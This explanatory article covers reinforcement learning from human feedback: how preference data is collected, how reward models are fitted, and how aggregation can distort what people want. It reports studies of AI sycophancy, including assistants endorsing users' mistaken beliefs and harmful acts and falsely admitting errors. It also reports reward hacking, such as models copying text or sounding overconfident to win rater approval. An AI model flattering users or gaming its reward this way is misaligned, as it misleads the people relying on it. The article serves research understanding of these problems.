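# Reinforcement learning from human feedback: reward models, their distortions, and whether the method treats symptoms or causes

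## What RLHF adds to a pretrained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers ask people which of two answers to the same prompt is better. They use many of these comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a single score. They then train the language model to write answers that score well. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind brought the method to deep learning in 2017, on simulated robots and video games, and by 2022 OpenAI was using it to turn the text predictor GPT-3 into a model that followed instructions. The method suits goals, such as helpfulness, that people can recognise but cannot write down as a formula.

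### What a base model does with a question

RLHF starts with a base model, a language model trained only to predict text. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Developers train it by showing it real text and adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the model's training text contained more than 10 trillion tokens.

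A base model responds to a question by continuing the text. On the web, an answer may follow a question, but so may ten more questions or a forum reply that misses the point. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Jan Leike, who then headed alignment research at OpenAI, gave the example of a request to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old. GPT-3 might respond with an account of gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, because it continues the request as if it were text on a random web page. The version tuned with human feedback replied that people went to the Moon, took pictures and sent them back for everyone to see.

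The prediction objective favours true statements only when they are also the likely continuation, so when a popular error dominates the pages on a subject, it favours the error. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues call the objective "misaligned" because predicting the next token of a web page is a different task from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Success at the first task does not guarantee success at the second.

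The model may still have the relevant knowledge. Raters liked GPT-3's outputs considerably better when a few examples of instruction-following came before the request, with no change to the model.

### The pipeline in outline

Post-training is all training after the base model is finished. Ouyang and colleagues tuned GPT-3 into InstructGPT in three steps that became the standard procedure.

The researchers began with supervised fine-tuning. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, some of which they had made up and others of which came from OpenAI's customers. The researchers then trained GPT-3 to predict those answers, using about 13,000 prompts. This is still text prediction, only on better text, so it has weaknesses that *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) had already described. The training objective doesn't distinguish serious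 errors, such as invented facts, from minor ones, such as a poor choice among synonyms. It also trains the model to imitate careless demonstrations as well as careful ones.

Contractors next ranked between four and nine answers to each of some 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 comparisons. The researchers trained a 6-billion-parameter reward model on these comparisons, so that the gap between two answers' scores predicts how likely a person is to prefer one over the other.

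The last step was reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts without human labels. The language model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable. Developers can then collect new comparisons on the improved model's answers and repeat the process.

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy, and the reward is the number it receives for an answer. Here the policy is the language model, treated as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. InstructGPT's reward combined the reward model's score with a penalty for moving too far from the model that supervised fine-tuning had produced. The penalty uses the KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For each answer the trained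 policy gives, the answer's probability under that policy is divided by its probability under the fine-tuned model, and the KL divergence is the average of the natural logarithm of this ratio. It is measured in nats and is zero if training changed nothing. The penalty's weight in the reward is β, so a small β permits strong optimisation.

Suppose a policy can give only three answers to the Moon-landing request, with the invented probabilities and scores below. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) gives the best policy under such a penalty, which multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(score/β) and then rescales the results to add up to one.

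| Answer | Starting probability | Score | After training, β = 1 | After training, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two plain sentences for a child | 10% | 2 | 58.7% | 93.5% |
| A lecture on gravity | 30% | 0 | 23.8% | 5.1% |
| A list of similar essay topics | 60% | −1 | 17.5% | 1.4% |

The policy's KL divergence from its starting point is 0.77 nats when β is 1 and 1.95 nats when β is 0.5. If the policy always gave the first answer, the divergence would be 2.30 nats, the natural logarithm of ten, because that answer had an initial probability of 0.1.

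Stiennon and colleagues give two practical uses for the penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps answers close to those the reward model was trained on, where its scores are meaningful. The penalty also helps with style tasks, where people judge the tone of a text but are not asked whether it makes sense. Ziegler and colleagues relied on it to keep their cheerful continuations coherent and on topic.

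### From simulated robots to InstructGPT

Reinforcement learning needs a reward function, and for many tasks nobody knows how to write one. Christiano, Leike and colleagues addressed this problem in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), which did not involve language. They showed contractors pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. They asked for comparisons rather than scores because people compared clips more consistently than they scored them. On eight simulated robotics tasks, policies learned from 700 comparisons performed nearly as well as those trained on the true reward. On seven Atari games, 5,500 comparisons gave mixed results, and in Qbert the agent never got past the first level with real human feedback. The most persuasive demonstration was a simulated one-legged robot that learned to do backflips without a hand-written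 reward function, from 900 comparisons that took less than an hour of human time.

Those experiments also produced an early example of a flawed learned reward. When the researchers collected comparisons only at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the goal in the game of Pong. The agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so it repeated the same volley endlessly. Collecting new comparisons throughout training helped prevent this.

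Ziegler and colleagues extended the method to text using a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Five thousand human judgements were enough to train it to continue a passage of fiction in a given style. Raters preferred its text to the original model's 88 per cent of the time when the aim was a happy tone and 86 per cent when it was vivid description. Summarising was harder. With 60,000 labels, the model mostly copied whole sentences from the source, yet raters preferred its summaries of Reddit posts to the human-written ones 96 per cent of the time. The researchers suspected that some raters were checking for copying as a quick test of accuracy, in which case the model had learned to satisfy that shortcut.

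A year later Stiennon and colleagues tried summaries again with larger models, more than 64,000 comparisons and much closer supervision of the raters. Their 1.3-billion-parameter model beat the human-written summaries 61 per cent of the time, against 43 per cent for a model ten times its size that had learned only from examples. Part of the gain came from the tuned models writing longer summaries. Controlling for length lowered their win rates by about 5 percentage points, but the 6.7-billion-parameter model still won about 65 per cent of the time.

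InstructGPT extended the method from one task to whatever customers asked for. Raters preferred answers from its 1.3-billion-parameter version to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When the two models were the same size, raters preferred the tuned one in 85 per cent of comparisons, and in 71 per cent when GPT-3 was given example prompts. On tasks such as summarization, where the answer should use only information from the input, the tuned models made things up about half as often as GPT-3 (21 per cent against 41).

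These figures describe the whole pipeline, so supervised fine-tuning accounts for some of the improvement. From worst to best, raters ranked GPT-3, GPT-3 with example prompts, the fine-tuned model, and the models that had also gone through reinforcement learning. Ouyang and colleagues found that raters who had supplied no training data preferred the tuned answers at about the same rate as those who had. But people can prefer a model's answers without the model being more truthful. The small model that beat GPT-3 in the headline comparison did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of its own size on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, although the larger tuned models improved. Tests of social bias showed no significant gain at any size.

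### A control layer over existing answers

RLHF can be described as a control layer because it shifts probability among answers the model can already give. It multiplies the model's original probabilities, as in the Moon-landing example, so an answer that starts with zero probability stays at zero, however high its score would be. A real language model gives almost every string some tiny probability, but reinforcement learning can only reward answers the policy produces during training, and one that would turn up once in a billion attempts goes unrewarded.

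The copying summariser is an example of this reweighting. Before any tuning, GPT-2 began its summary of a news article with the article's first three words 10.4 per cent of the time. After tuning on human judgements, it did so 77.6 per cent of the time, although nobody had built in a copying mechanism. Ziegler and colleagues explain that the original model occasionally copied, was accurate when it did, and so earned reward for copying.

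OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) similarly says that the InstructGPT process "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to draw out with prompts alone. The company reasoned that the tuning had limited room to teach anything new because it used less than 2 per cent of the computation and data of pretraining. This is a reason to expect reweighting, but it doesn't measure how much occurred.

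RLHF changes more than a model's style. In *Lecture 9* of his course on RLHF, Lambert recalls that around 2023 many people dismissed the method as "just style transfer", and he answers with results from openly documented models. In one of them, Tülu 3, training on preferences improved mathematics and coding as well as chat, compared with supervised fine-tuning alone. Such gains are compatible with reweighting. A model that solves a problem on one attempt in five can already produce a correct solution, and training it to do so most of the time is a real improvement for users.

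RLHF also controls the policy through a learned score rather than written rules. Ouyang and colleagues wrote detailed instructions for the contractors, but the policy never received them. It received a score from a model that had generalised from the contractors' choices. If the instructions forbid invented facts but the contractors fail to notice a well-written invention, the score will favour the invention, and there is no separate rule to correct it.

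### One reward among several

By 2026, human preference was one of several sources of reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) lists it alongside verifiable rewards and rubric rewards. Verifiable rewards come from an automatic check, such as comparing an answer with the known solution to a maths problem. For rubric rewards, a language model judges a response on each of a set of explicit criteria, and the results are combined into a score. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) cites technical reports from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Xiaomi as evidence that rubrics, model-written judgements and program-based checks all matter in large-scale post-training.

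Preference data is still part of this mixture. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 includes "preference data used during reinforcement learning" among the text that the model trained on. This shows that such data is in use at the frontier, but not how much it counts relative to other rewards. Automatic checks cover only part of what developers want. A test can confirm that a proof or a program is right, but it can't determine how long the answer should be or how it should address the reader. Rubrics can cover more of what developers want, but the quality of their scores is limited by the model that applies them.

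Developers can also improve a model's alignment by means other than reward. In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI attributes the model's better alignment to changes ranging from the composition of the pretraining data to the grading of answers during reinforcement learning.

When a learned score guides training, it may differ from what people wanted. Any systematic difference is a distortion. One distortion caused the Pong agent's endless volleys. According to Lambert, another caused the flattery in a GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew within days in April 2025. What does the score distort, and at which step of the pipeline does each distortion enter?

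Even if the score were perfect, there would still be the harder question of whether training a model on it removes whatever in the model causes bad answers or only makes those answers rarer.

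## Collecting judgements: who compares the answers and what they favour

A reward model learns what people want only from the comparisons, so distortions can enter the data before any training begins. If raters consistently pick the more confident of two answers, the reward model will learn to give confident answers higher scores, and it will learn this preference more precisely from more comparisons of the same kind. The size of the distortion depends on who the raters are, what developers ask them to do and which answers they see.

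### Choosing the judges and the question

Developers can hire raters, recruit experts or collect feedback from users. Hired raters, such as the contractors who worked on InstructGPT, can judge answers to thousands of prompts under the same instructions, but they often judge answers to questions somebody else asked. A doctor or a programmer will catch errors that a general rater misses, but each judgement costs more. Users know what they wanted and charge nothing, but they follow no instructions and may reward whatever pleased them at the time.

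A reward model can learn opposite preferences depending on who judges the answers. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, compared seven public preference datasets. One comes from LMArena, a website where visitors put a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning there by 31 percentage points. The researchers read the examples and found that the refusals were often correct responses to toxic requests, and that voters had overwhelmingly chosen the less safe answer. In HH-RLHF, a dataset that Anthropic built from crowd-workers' choices, going along with a violent or illegal request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 14 points. Developers commonly mix such datasets, so their training data may contain contradictory labels.

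The form of the judgement also matters. In a pairwise choice, the judge only picks the better of two answers. Ranking several answers produces more comparisons from the same reading, but those comparisons are not independent. If an InstructGPT contractor misread one answer out of nine, the mistake affected eight of the 36 resulting comparisons. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rates a single answer. These ratings are easy to collect from users, but people differ in how good an answer must be before they give it a thumbs-up, and the rating does not show whether a better answer was possible. None of these forms records the judge's reasons.

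Developers give raters written instructions on which quality to prioritise when two conflict. OpenAI told InstructGPT's raters to put helpfulness to the user first when they labelled training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first when they evaluated the finished models. The reward model therefore learned different priorities from those OpenAI applied in its final tests.

Identical instructions to annotators can produce different data if the answers they compare are generated differently. For two of the datasets that Movva and colleagues examined, PRISM and Community Alignment, researchers asked annotators to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 language models at high temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random. Those answers differed mainly in style, tone and whether the model would engage with the topic. For Community Alignment,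 researchers prompted one model to write four answers with diverse values, so the answers differed more in substance, for example in whether they recommended luxury or budget options. Raters can express a preference only about something that varies between the answers they see, so they cannot vote against a fault that both answers in every pair share.

The choice of prompts can also mislead a reward model. In Community Alignment, answers lost 34 points for emphasising environmental sustainability, although three quarters of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. Movva and colleagues read the examples and concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to what the annotators had asked. A reward model trained on these labels might still mark answers down for emphasising sustainability when a user asks about it.

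### How often raters agree

InstructGPT's raters agreed about 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if they had chosen at random. This limits how well any reward model can predict an individual rater's choice. Suppose a share p of raters prefers the more popular answer in a pair. Two raters picked at random agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². A perfect reward model, which always picks the more popular answer, matches a random rater with probability p.

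If every pair were equally contested, 73 per cent agreement would mean that each rater had an 84 per cent chance of picking the more popular answer, so the best possible accuracy would be 84 per cent. But the same agreement could arise if raters were unanimous on 46 per cent of pairs and evenly split on the rest. A perfect model would then be right on all of the first group and half of the second, or 73 per cent overall. Real data will fall between these extremes.

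Reward models have scored near the bottom of that range. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) cites an accuracy of about 72 per cent for a 52-billion-parameter model trained on HH-RLHF. Different raters labelled that dataset, so the InstructGPT ceiling does not strictly apply, but 72 per cent is not obviously a failure.

Movva and colleagues more recently estimated how predictable the labels are. They removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths problems, and then trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model to predict people's choices. Its average AUC was 0.766, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. If the first answer won in one pair and the second won in another, the AUC is the chance that the model gives the first answer better odds in the pair where it won. Models with 8 billion parameters did about as well, which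 suggests that noise in the labels limited performance more than model size did.

Annotators sometimes disagree because their tastes differ. Most annotators in Community Alignment preferred bulleted lists to paragraphs, but an estimated 18 per cent preferred paragraphs, and a single score cannot satisfy both groups. Other disagreement comes from slips of attention, which developers can average out by collecting several judgements of each pair. Averaging does not correct a mistake that most raters make in the same direction, and such a mistake raises the agreement rate.

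### What wins besides quality

Movva and colleagues wanted to find out what raters favour without relying on a list of suspects, such as length or politeness, which could miss features nobody had thought of. They turned each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and subtracted one answer's numbers from the other's. They then trained a small network, called a sparse autoencoder, to describe each difference using about four of 32 possible features. A language model put each feature into words, and the researchers estimated how much each one changed an answer's chance of winning, controlling for length. The table gives some of their results, in percentage points. The Reddit data consists of users' preferences among replies to posts.

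| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| HH-RLHF | Direct advice instead of a clarifying question | +7 |
| HH-RLHF | Uncertainty or deflection instead of a direct answer | −14 |
| PRISM | Neutral, formal tone | +9 |
| PRISM | No personal opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Optimistic framing that leaves out criticism | +12 |
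| Reddit | A definitive, unqualified answer | +8 |

These are correlations, and many of the choices behind them were probably sensible. Rejecting "I'm not sure" in favour of a useful answer is reasonable. But the label records only the choice, not the reason for it, so a reward model can fit it equally well by learning that uncertainty is bad. Movva and colleagues flag this feature as open to reward hacking, meaning that a model could score well in a way the designers did not intend, in this case by sounding sure of everything.

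Confident wording can also keep raters from noticing errors. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) describes an experiment that varied how assertive and complex a model's outputs were. Annotators preferred assertive outputs, and assertiveness also skewed their marking of errors, so asking the same raters to check facts more carefully is only a partial remedy. Their overall preference scores reflected many kinds of error but gave too little weight to factual mistakes and inconsistency. The paper also reports preliminary evidence that RLHF makes outputs disproportionately more assertive.

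### The preference for agreement

Sycophancy means endorsing a user's stated or implied view even when it is wrong. Sharma and colleagues found it in all five assistants they tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user questioned its answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to mistakes on 98 per cent of questions. Developers had trained all five assistants with human feedback, so the researchers looked for a cause in that feedback.

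"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" analyses 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, which GPT-4 compared on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more empathetic. A simple statistical model based on these features alone predicted people's choices 71.3 per cent of the time, about as well as a 52-billion-parameter reward model. No single feature shifted an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 per cent. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the first. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred.

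In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. They compared answers that agreed with the user against answers that corrected the misconception. The reward model behind Claude 2, which was trained on both human and AI judgements, scored the agreeable falsehood above a bare correction 95 per cent of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the error above the falsehood, but for the hardest misconceptions the falsehood scored higher 45 per cent of the time. Crowd-workers, who could not look anything up, also tended to choose the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

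The test was deliberately severe, because each false answer was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts. The results therefore show how well a polished falsehood can do, but give little evidence of how often raters meet one. The test was also lenient in one way, because the crowd-workers were judging someone else's argument with a machine and did not hold the mistaken belief themselves.

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) had people judge answers from the user's position. They first measured how often 11 models, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, endorsed what users had done or proposed to do. Across 11,587 prompts, the models did so 49 per cent more often than people did, on average. For everyday requests for advice, the human rate was 39 per cent, and the paper gives the models' rate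 as 48 per cent higher. The paper's chart plots differences from the human rate, so this probably means 48 percentage points, which would put the models at about 87 per cent.

The other prompts were about bad behaviour. Cheng and colleagues took 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had blamed the poster in every case, but the models took the poster's side in 51 per cent of them. The researchers also used 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as forging a signature. Of the replies that took a clear position, 47 per cent endorsed the act.

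Three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States then measured how such answers affect people. In two, 1,605 participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute and read a reply that either affirmed or disapproved of their conduct. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. One version of the chatbot endorsed people about as often as commercial systems do, and the other did not.

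Participants who received affirming replies rated themselves 25 to 62 per cent more in the right and were 10 to 28 per cent less willing to repair the relationship. The effects were smallest in the live conversations. In letters to the other person, 75 per cent of participants apologised or admitted fault after disapproving replies, compared with 50 per cent after affirming ones. Neither a machine-like tone nor a label saying an AI wrote the replies significantly changed these effects.

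Participants nevertheless rated the affirming replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality. They were also 13 per cent more willing to come back with similar questions in the two experiments for which Cheng and colleagues give percentages. Participants reported 6 to 8 per cent more trust in the model's competence and 6 to 9 per cent more in its integrity. Developers who trained models on such ratings would reward the answers that left people less willing to apologise.

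Each participant saw only one kind of reply, so these results are closer to thumbs-up data than to pairwise choices. Someone shown both replies side by side might choose differently. The replies either affirmed the participant or disapproved outright. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition because participants often read neutral replies as approval. The experiments don't show how participants would have responded to a tactful correction.

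They do suggest that it matters whether the judge has a stake in the answer. Reddit users had blamed one person in the imagined disputes, but participants who took that person's place gave higher ratings to the reply that excused them. The preference datasets contain a similar contrast. Reddit users favour replies that are critical and stress negative consequences, while annotators in Community Alignment, who started the conversations themselves, give such replies lower ratings. Developers who collect judgements from users instead of hired raters may therefore be choosing judges with a stake in the answer.

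OpenAI admitted that it had focused too heavily on short-term user feedback when it tuned the GPT-4o update it later withdrew, according to The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*. The same article describes an Anthropic analysis of 1.5 million Claude conversations, some of which undermined users' ability to make decisions, although users had at first rated such conversations positively.

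But judges who favour agreement did not necessarily make a particular model sycophantic. Sharma and colleagues noted that Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) followed this up with three open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. On three tests of sycophancy, the copies that had gone through supervised fine-tuning scored at least 92 per cent as high as those that had also trained on preferences. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine cases, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

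These models are small and learned directly from preference data, without a separate reward model, so the result may not hold for full RLHF on a frontier system. Even so, it suggests that anyone who blames raters for a model's flattery needs to measure how much the model flattered people before it was trained on their judgements.

### Replacing the human judge

The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* describes preferences as what developers use when there is no right answer, such as when choosing the better of two poems. When there is a right answer, an automatic check can replace the judge. Developers can ask another model to judge much of the rest.

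In constitutional AI, a model judges answers against a list of written principles. This removes much of the cost of human labelling and lets others read and dispute the standard. Claude 2's reward model used human labels for helpfulness and AI labels for harmlessness. But a principle such as "choose the more honest answer" still needs interpreting, and the judging model's interpretation depends on its own training. If that training included human preferences, its judgements may reproduce the raters' biases.

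Written guidance can still make a measurable difference. Sharma and colleagues gave Claude 2's reward model a preface in which the user explicitly asks for truthful answers. When they used it to pick the best of several answers, its picks were consistently less sycophantic than those of the same model without the preface, though it fell well short of a perfect judge. Given 4,096 deliberately sycophantic attempts to choose from, the model without the preface picked a sycophantic answer for about 75 per cent of the hardest misconceptions. A judge that always preferred the truth did so for about 25 per cent, because in those cases the attempts apparently included no truthful answer.

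Developers can also work backwards from people's choices to a set of principles. *Inverse Constitutional AI* presents an algorithm that looks for the short list of principles that best allows a language model to reproduce those choices. This can expose a bias in the raters before anyone trains a model on their labels.

Movva and colleagues found the LMArena comparisons in which people had most clearly favoured unsafe content over a refusal, and reversed the labels on up to 1,000 of them. A reward model trained on the original votes picked the right answer in 8.9 per cent of safety tests, where guessing would score 25 per cent. A model trained on the changed labels scored 46.2 per cent, with no loss on the other tests. The method keeps the human data, but somebody must decide which preferences count as mistakes.

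A rubric gives no direct credit for a confident tone unless a criterion mentions it, though the tone may still sway the model that applies the rubric. Rubrics also give no credit for qualities that nobody wrote down. Adding a criterion to fix one fault can encourage another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) penalised long answers. The model then wrote shorter ones but became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions.

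Automatically checkable rewards remove the judge's taste from the grading, but they ignore whatever the check does not cover. A reward for correct arithmetic, for example, gives a model no reason to stop agreeing with people about politics. Yang and colleagues measured sycophancy in three models, two of which, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, went through a further stage of reinforcement learning with checkable rewards after preference training. Sycophancy scores rose across that stage in five of the six comparisons. Most of the changes were small, but OLMo 3 went from siding with the user's stated opinion 81.8 per cent of the time to 93.5 per cent. Two models are too few to establish that checkable rewards cause sycophancy.

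## Turning comparisons into a reward score

A comparison records only which of two answers a rater chose, but reinforcement learning needs a number for each answer. To get one, developers assume that every answer has a hidden score and that the difference between two answers' scores determines how often people choose one over the other. They then look for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable.

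### The Bradley–Terry model and its loss

The usual form of this assumption is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

Here r is the score, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If two answers have equal scores, raters choose each half the time. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73 per cent chance of being chosen, a gap of 2 gives it 88 per cent, and a gap of 5 gives it 99.3 per cent. The probability rises more slowly as the gap grows, which matters when raters disagree.

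For each comparison in which a rater chose A over B, the training loss is −log σ(r(A) − r(B)). The loss is 0.13 if the model already scores A higher by 2, 0.69 if it scores the two equally, and 2.13 if it scores B higher by 2. The strength of the push to widen the gap in A's favor equals the probability the model gave to the rater choosing B, so a confident mistake changes the model much more than a confident correct prediction.

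The reward model is usually a language model in which developers have replaced the last layer, which computes next-token probabilities, with one that computes a score. The score is a single weighted sum of the network's internal numbers. Developers run the network on the prompt with answer A and again with answer B, calculate a loss from the difference between the two scores, and adjust the parameters to reduce the loss. They can train the new layer alone but often train the rest of the network with it (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*).

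Suppose a user states a mistaken belief, and 62% of the time raters prefer an answer that agrees with it to one that corrects it. If the agreeable answer scores d higher than the correction, the average loss is −0.62 log σ(d) − 0.38 log σ(−d). This is lowest when σ(d) = 0.62, so the fitted gap is ln(62/38), or about 0.49, which correctly reflects the raters' choices. How much this gap changes the policy depends on the later optimisation.

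When a prompt has many agreeable and corrective answers, the overall win rate can be a misleading guide to which kind scores higher on average. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows that, if the Bradley–Terry model holds, agreeable answers score higher on average exactly when their average log-odds of beating the corrections are positive. The log-odds of a 62 per cent win rate, for instance, are ln(62/38). Suppose one agreeable answer beats each of nine corrections 60 per cent of the time but loses to a tenth 99 per cent of the time. It wins 54 per cent of comparisons overall, yet the corrections score 0.09 higher on average, because the tenth scores 4.6 higher than the agreeable answer.

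### What the comparisons leave open

Raters compare answers to the same prompt, and the reward model's loss depends only on the difference between the answers' scores. Adding 10 to the score of every answer to one prompt would not change the model's predictions of which answers raters prefer, so an answer that scores 3 on one prompt is not necessarily better than an answer that scores 1 on another. This does little harm in KL-penalised training, where a constant added to the score of every answer to a prompt cancels out when the answers' probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1.

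The size of a gap reflects how consistently people choose, not how much the choice matters to them. If every rater prefers the answer without a spelling mistake, the model can always lower its loss by widening the gap. If raters split 53 to 47 over two pieces of medical advice, the fitted gap is 0.12, even if one of them could do serious harm. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent developers take a majority vote among raters and train only on the winning label. This makes a 62 to 38 split look unanimous before fitting begins.

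Raters never compared most of the answers that a reward model scores. The reward model must generalise to new answers and new prompts, and from a sample of raters to everyone who will use the language model. It can do so because the same parameters produce every score. A comparison of answers about cookery may therefore also change the scores of answers about law. But the loss does not directly constrain scores for answers unlike those that raters saw, and reinforcement learning may well produce such answers.

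Sharing parameters can even make the model rank two answers in the opposite order to every rater. Suppose a reward model scores an answer by multiplying its length by a single weight. Every rater prefers a 100-word answer to a padded 110-word version, but 90 per cent prefer a 500-word answer to either. The weight that fits best is positive, because the differences of about 400 words affect the loss far more than the 10-word difference. The padded version therefore scores higher than the original, although no rater preferred it.

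Real reward models use far more than length, but the problem can persist. Halpern and colleagues describe a theorem about models that compute a weighted sum of fixed features. For a broad class of losses, including the Bradley–Terry loss, such a model can rank a pair of answers contrary to every rater's preference. Later work extended the result to more flexible models. The theorem does not show how often this happens in practice.

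### When raters want different things

Giving each answer a single score assumes that raters share an opinion and that their disagreements are noise. Suppose instead that raters fall into two groups with different needs. Sixty per cent prefer A by 2 units of utility, a numerical measure of how good an answer is for a person, and 40 per cent prefer B by 5 units. Each rater chooses according to a Bradley–Terry model based on their own utilities.

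The first group picks A 88.1 per cent of the time and the second picks it 0.7 per cent of the time. A therefore wins 0.6 × 0.881 + 0.4 × 0.007, or about 53 per cent of comparisons, so the reward model scores A 0.12 higher than B. But B's average utility is higher by 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 2 = 0.8.

This reversal happens because the logistic curve flattens for strong preferences. The second group's preference is two and a half times as strong as the first group's, but the second group chooses its favourite only slightly more often, 99.3 per cent of the time compared with 88.1 per cent. Even if that group preferred B by 50 units, A would still win about 53 per cent of comparisons. If both preferences were a tenth as strong, at 0.2 and 0.5 units, A would win only 48 per cent and the reward model would correctly favour B. Small differences fall on the nearly straight part of the curve, where a preference's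 effect on the win rate is roughly proportional to its strength.

Collecting more comparisons does not help if each rater makes only one. A population in which everyone prefers A by 0.12 units would also choose A 53 per cent of the time, so its comparisons would look the same as those from the divided population, even though A is better on average for the first population and B is better for the second.

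In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove a general version of this limit. They use the term hidden context for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity or instructions. With hidden context, no deterministic method can always rank answers by average utility from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. In their setup, raters choose without noise, so the comparisons don't show how strong a preference is, and A would win exactly 60 per cent of the time in the example above.

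They illustrate the problem with a hypothetical assistant for college applicants. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on their comparisons makes the assistant mention the grant less often, which benefits most users slightly but badly hurts the students who needed the information.

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the fitted score ranks answers by Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule, rather than by average utility. An answer's Borda count is its average chance of beating the other answers in the comparison set. The result assumes that the model is fitted to the true win rates and can assign any score to each answer.

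The proof starts at the minimum of the loss, where changing any one answer's score cannot reduce the loss further. This is true only if the model's predicted average win rate for each answer equals the actual one. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate against the same set of answers, so the order of the scores must match the order of the actual win rates. Halpern and colleagues trace the equality between predicted and actual win rates to a 1929 paper by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo on ranking players in tournaments.

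The Borda count averages an answer's win rates against the other answers, so adding another answer can reverse a ranking. Suppose developers add C to the example, a weaker version of B that everyone likes 2 units less. B beats C 88 per cent of the time, while A beats C only 61 per cent of the time. The average win rates are now 67 per cent for B and 57 per cent for A, so the reward model ranks B first, even though no rater's preferences have changed and A still beats B when raters compare the two directly. If developers had added a weaker version of A instead, A's lead would have grown.

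Language models often produce the same answer in many wordings, so near-copies are likely to be added to the comparisons. How many reach the raters depends on how developers sample and filter answers, not on what people want. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours, so that adding a near-copy barely changes the other scores. To use it, developers must first decide when two answers count as close.

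Borda counts tend to favour answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate. Critics say this rewards blandness, but it can also be a safeguard. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that giving full weight to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. They also show that the Borda ranking matches average utility when individual departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer. The Pell Grant example breaks this condition because information about the grant matters far more to some students than to others.

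### How much average utility can be lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, use a ratio from voting theory to measure how much average utility a method loses. The ratio is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method obtains. A ratio of 1 means that no utility is lost, and a ratio of 2 means that users get, on average, half the utility they could have had. A method's distortion is its highest ratio over all possible populations.

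The ratio needs a common scale with a zero point. In the example with only A and B, each group's less preferred answer has a utility of 0, and 5 units are rescaled to 1. A is worth 0.4 to the majority and 0 to the minority, for an average of 0.24. B is worth 0 to the majority and 1 to the minority, for an average of 0.40. A policy that always gives answer A has a ratio of 0.40/0.24, or 1.67.

Gölz and colleagues consider one prompt with a fixed list of possible answers. Each user assigns every answer a utility between 0 and 1 and prefers x to y with probability σ(η × (utility of x − utility of y)). With a larger η, users more reliably choose the answer they value more. (The paper calls this number β, but it is unrelated to the weight of the KL penalty.) The number of comparisons grows without limit and the reward model can give each answer any score, so neither a shortage of data nor a small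 network contributes to the loss.

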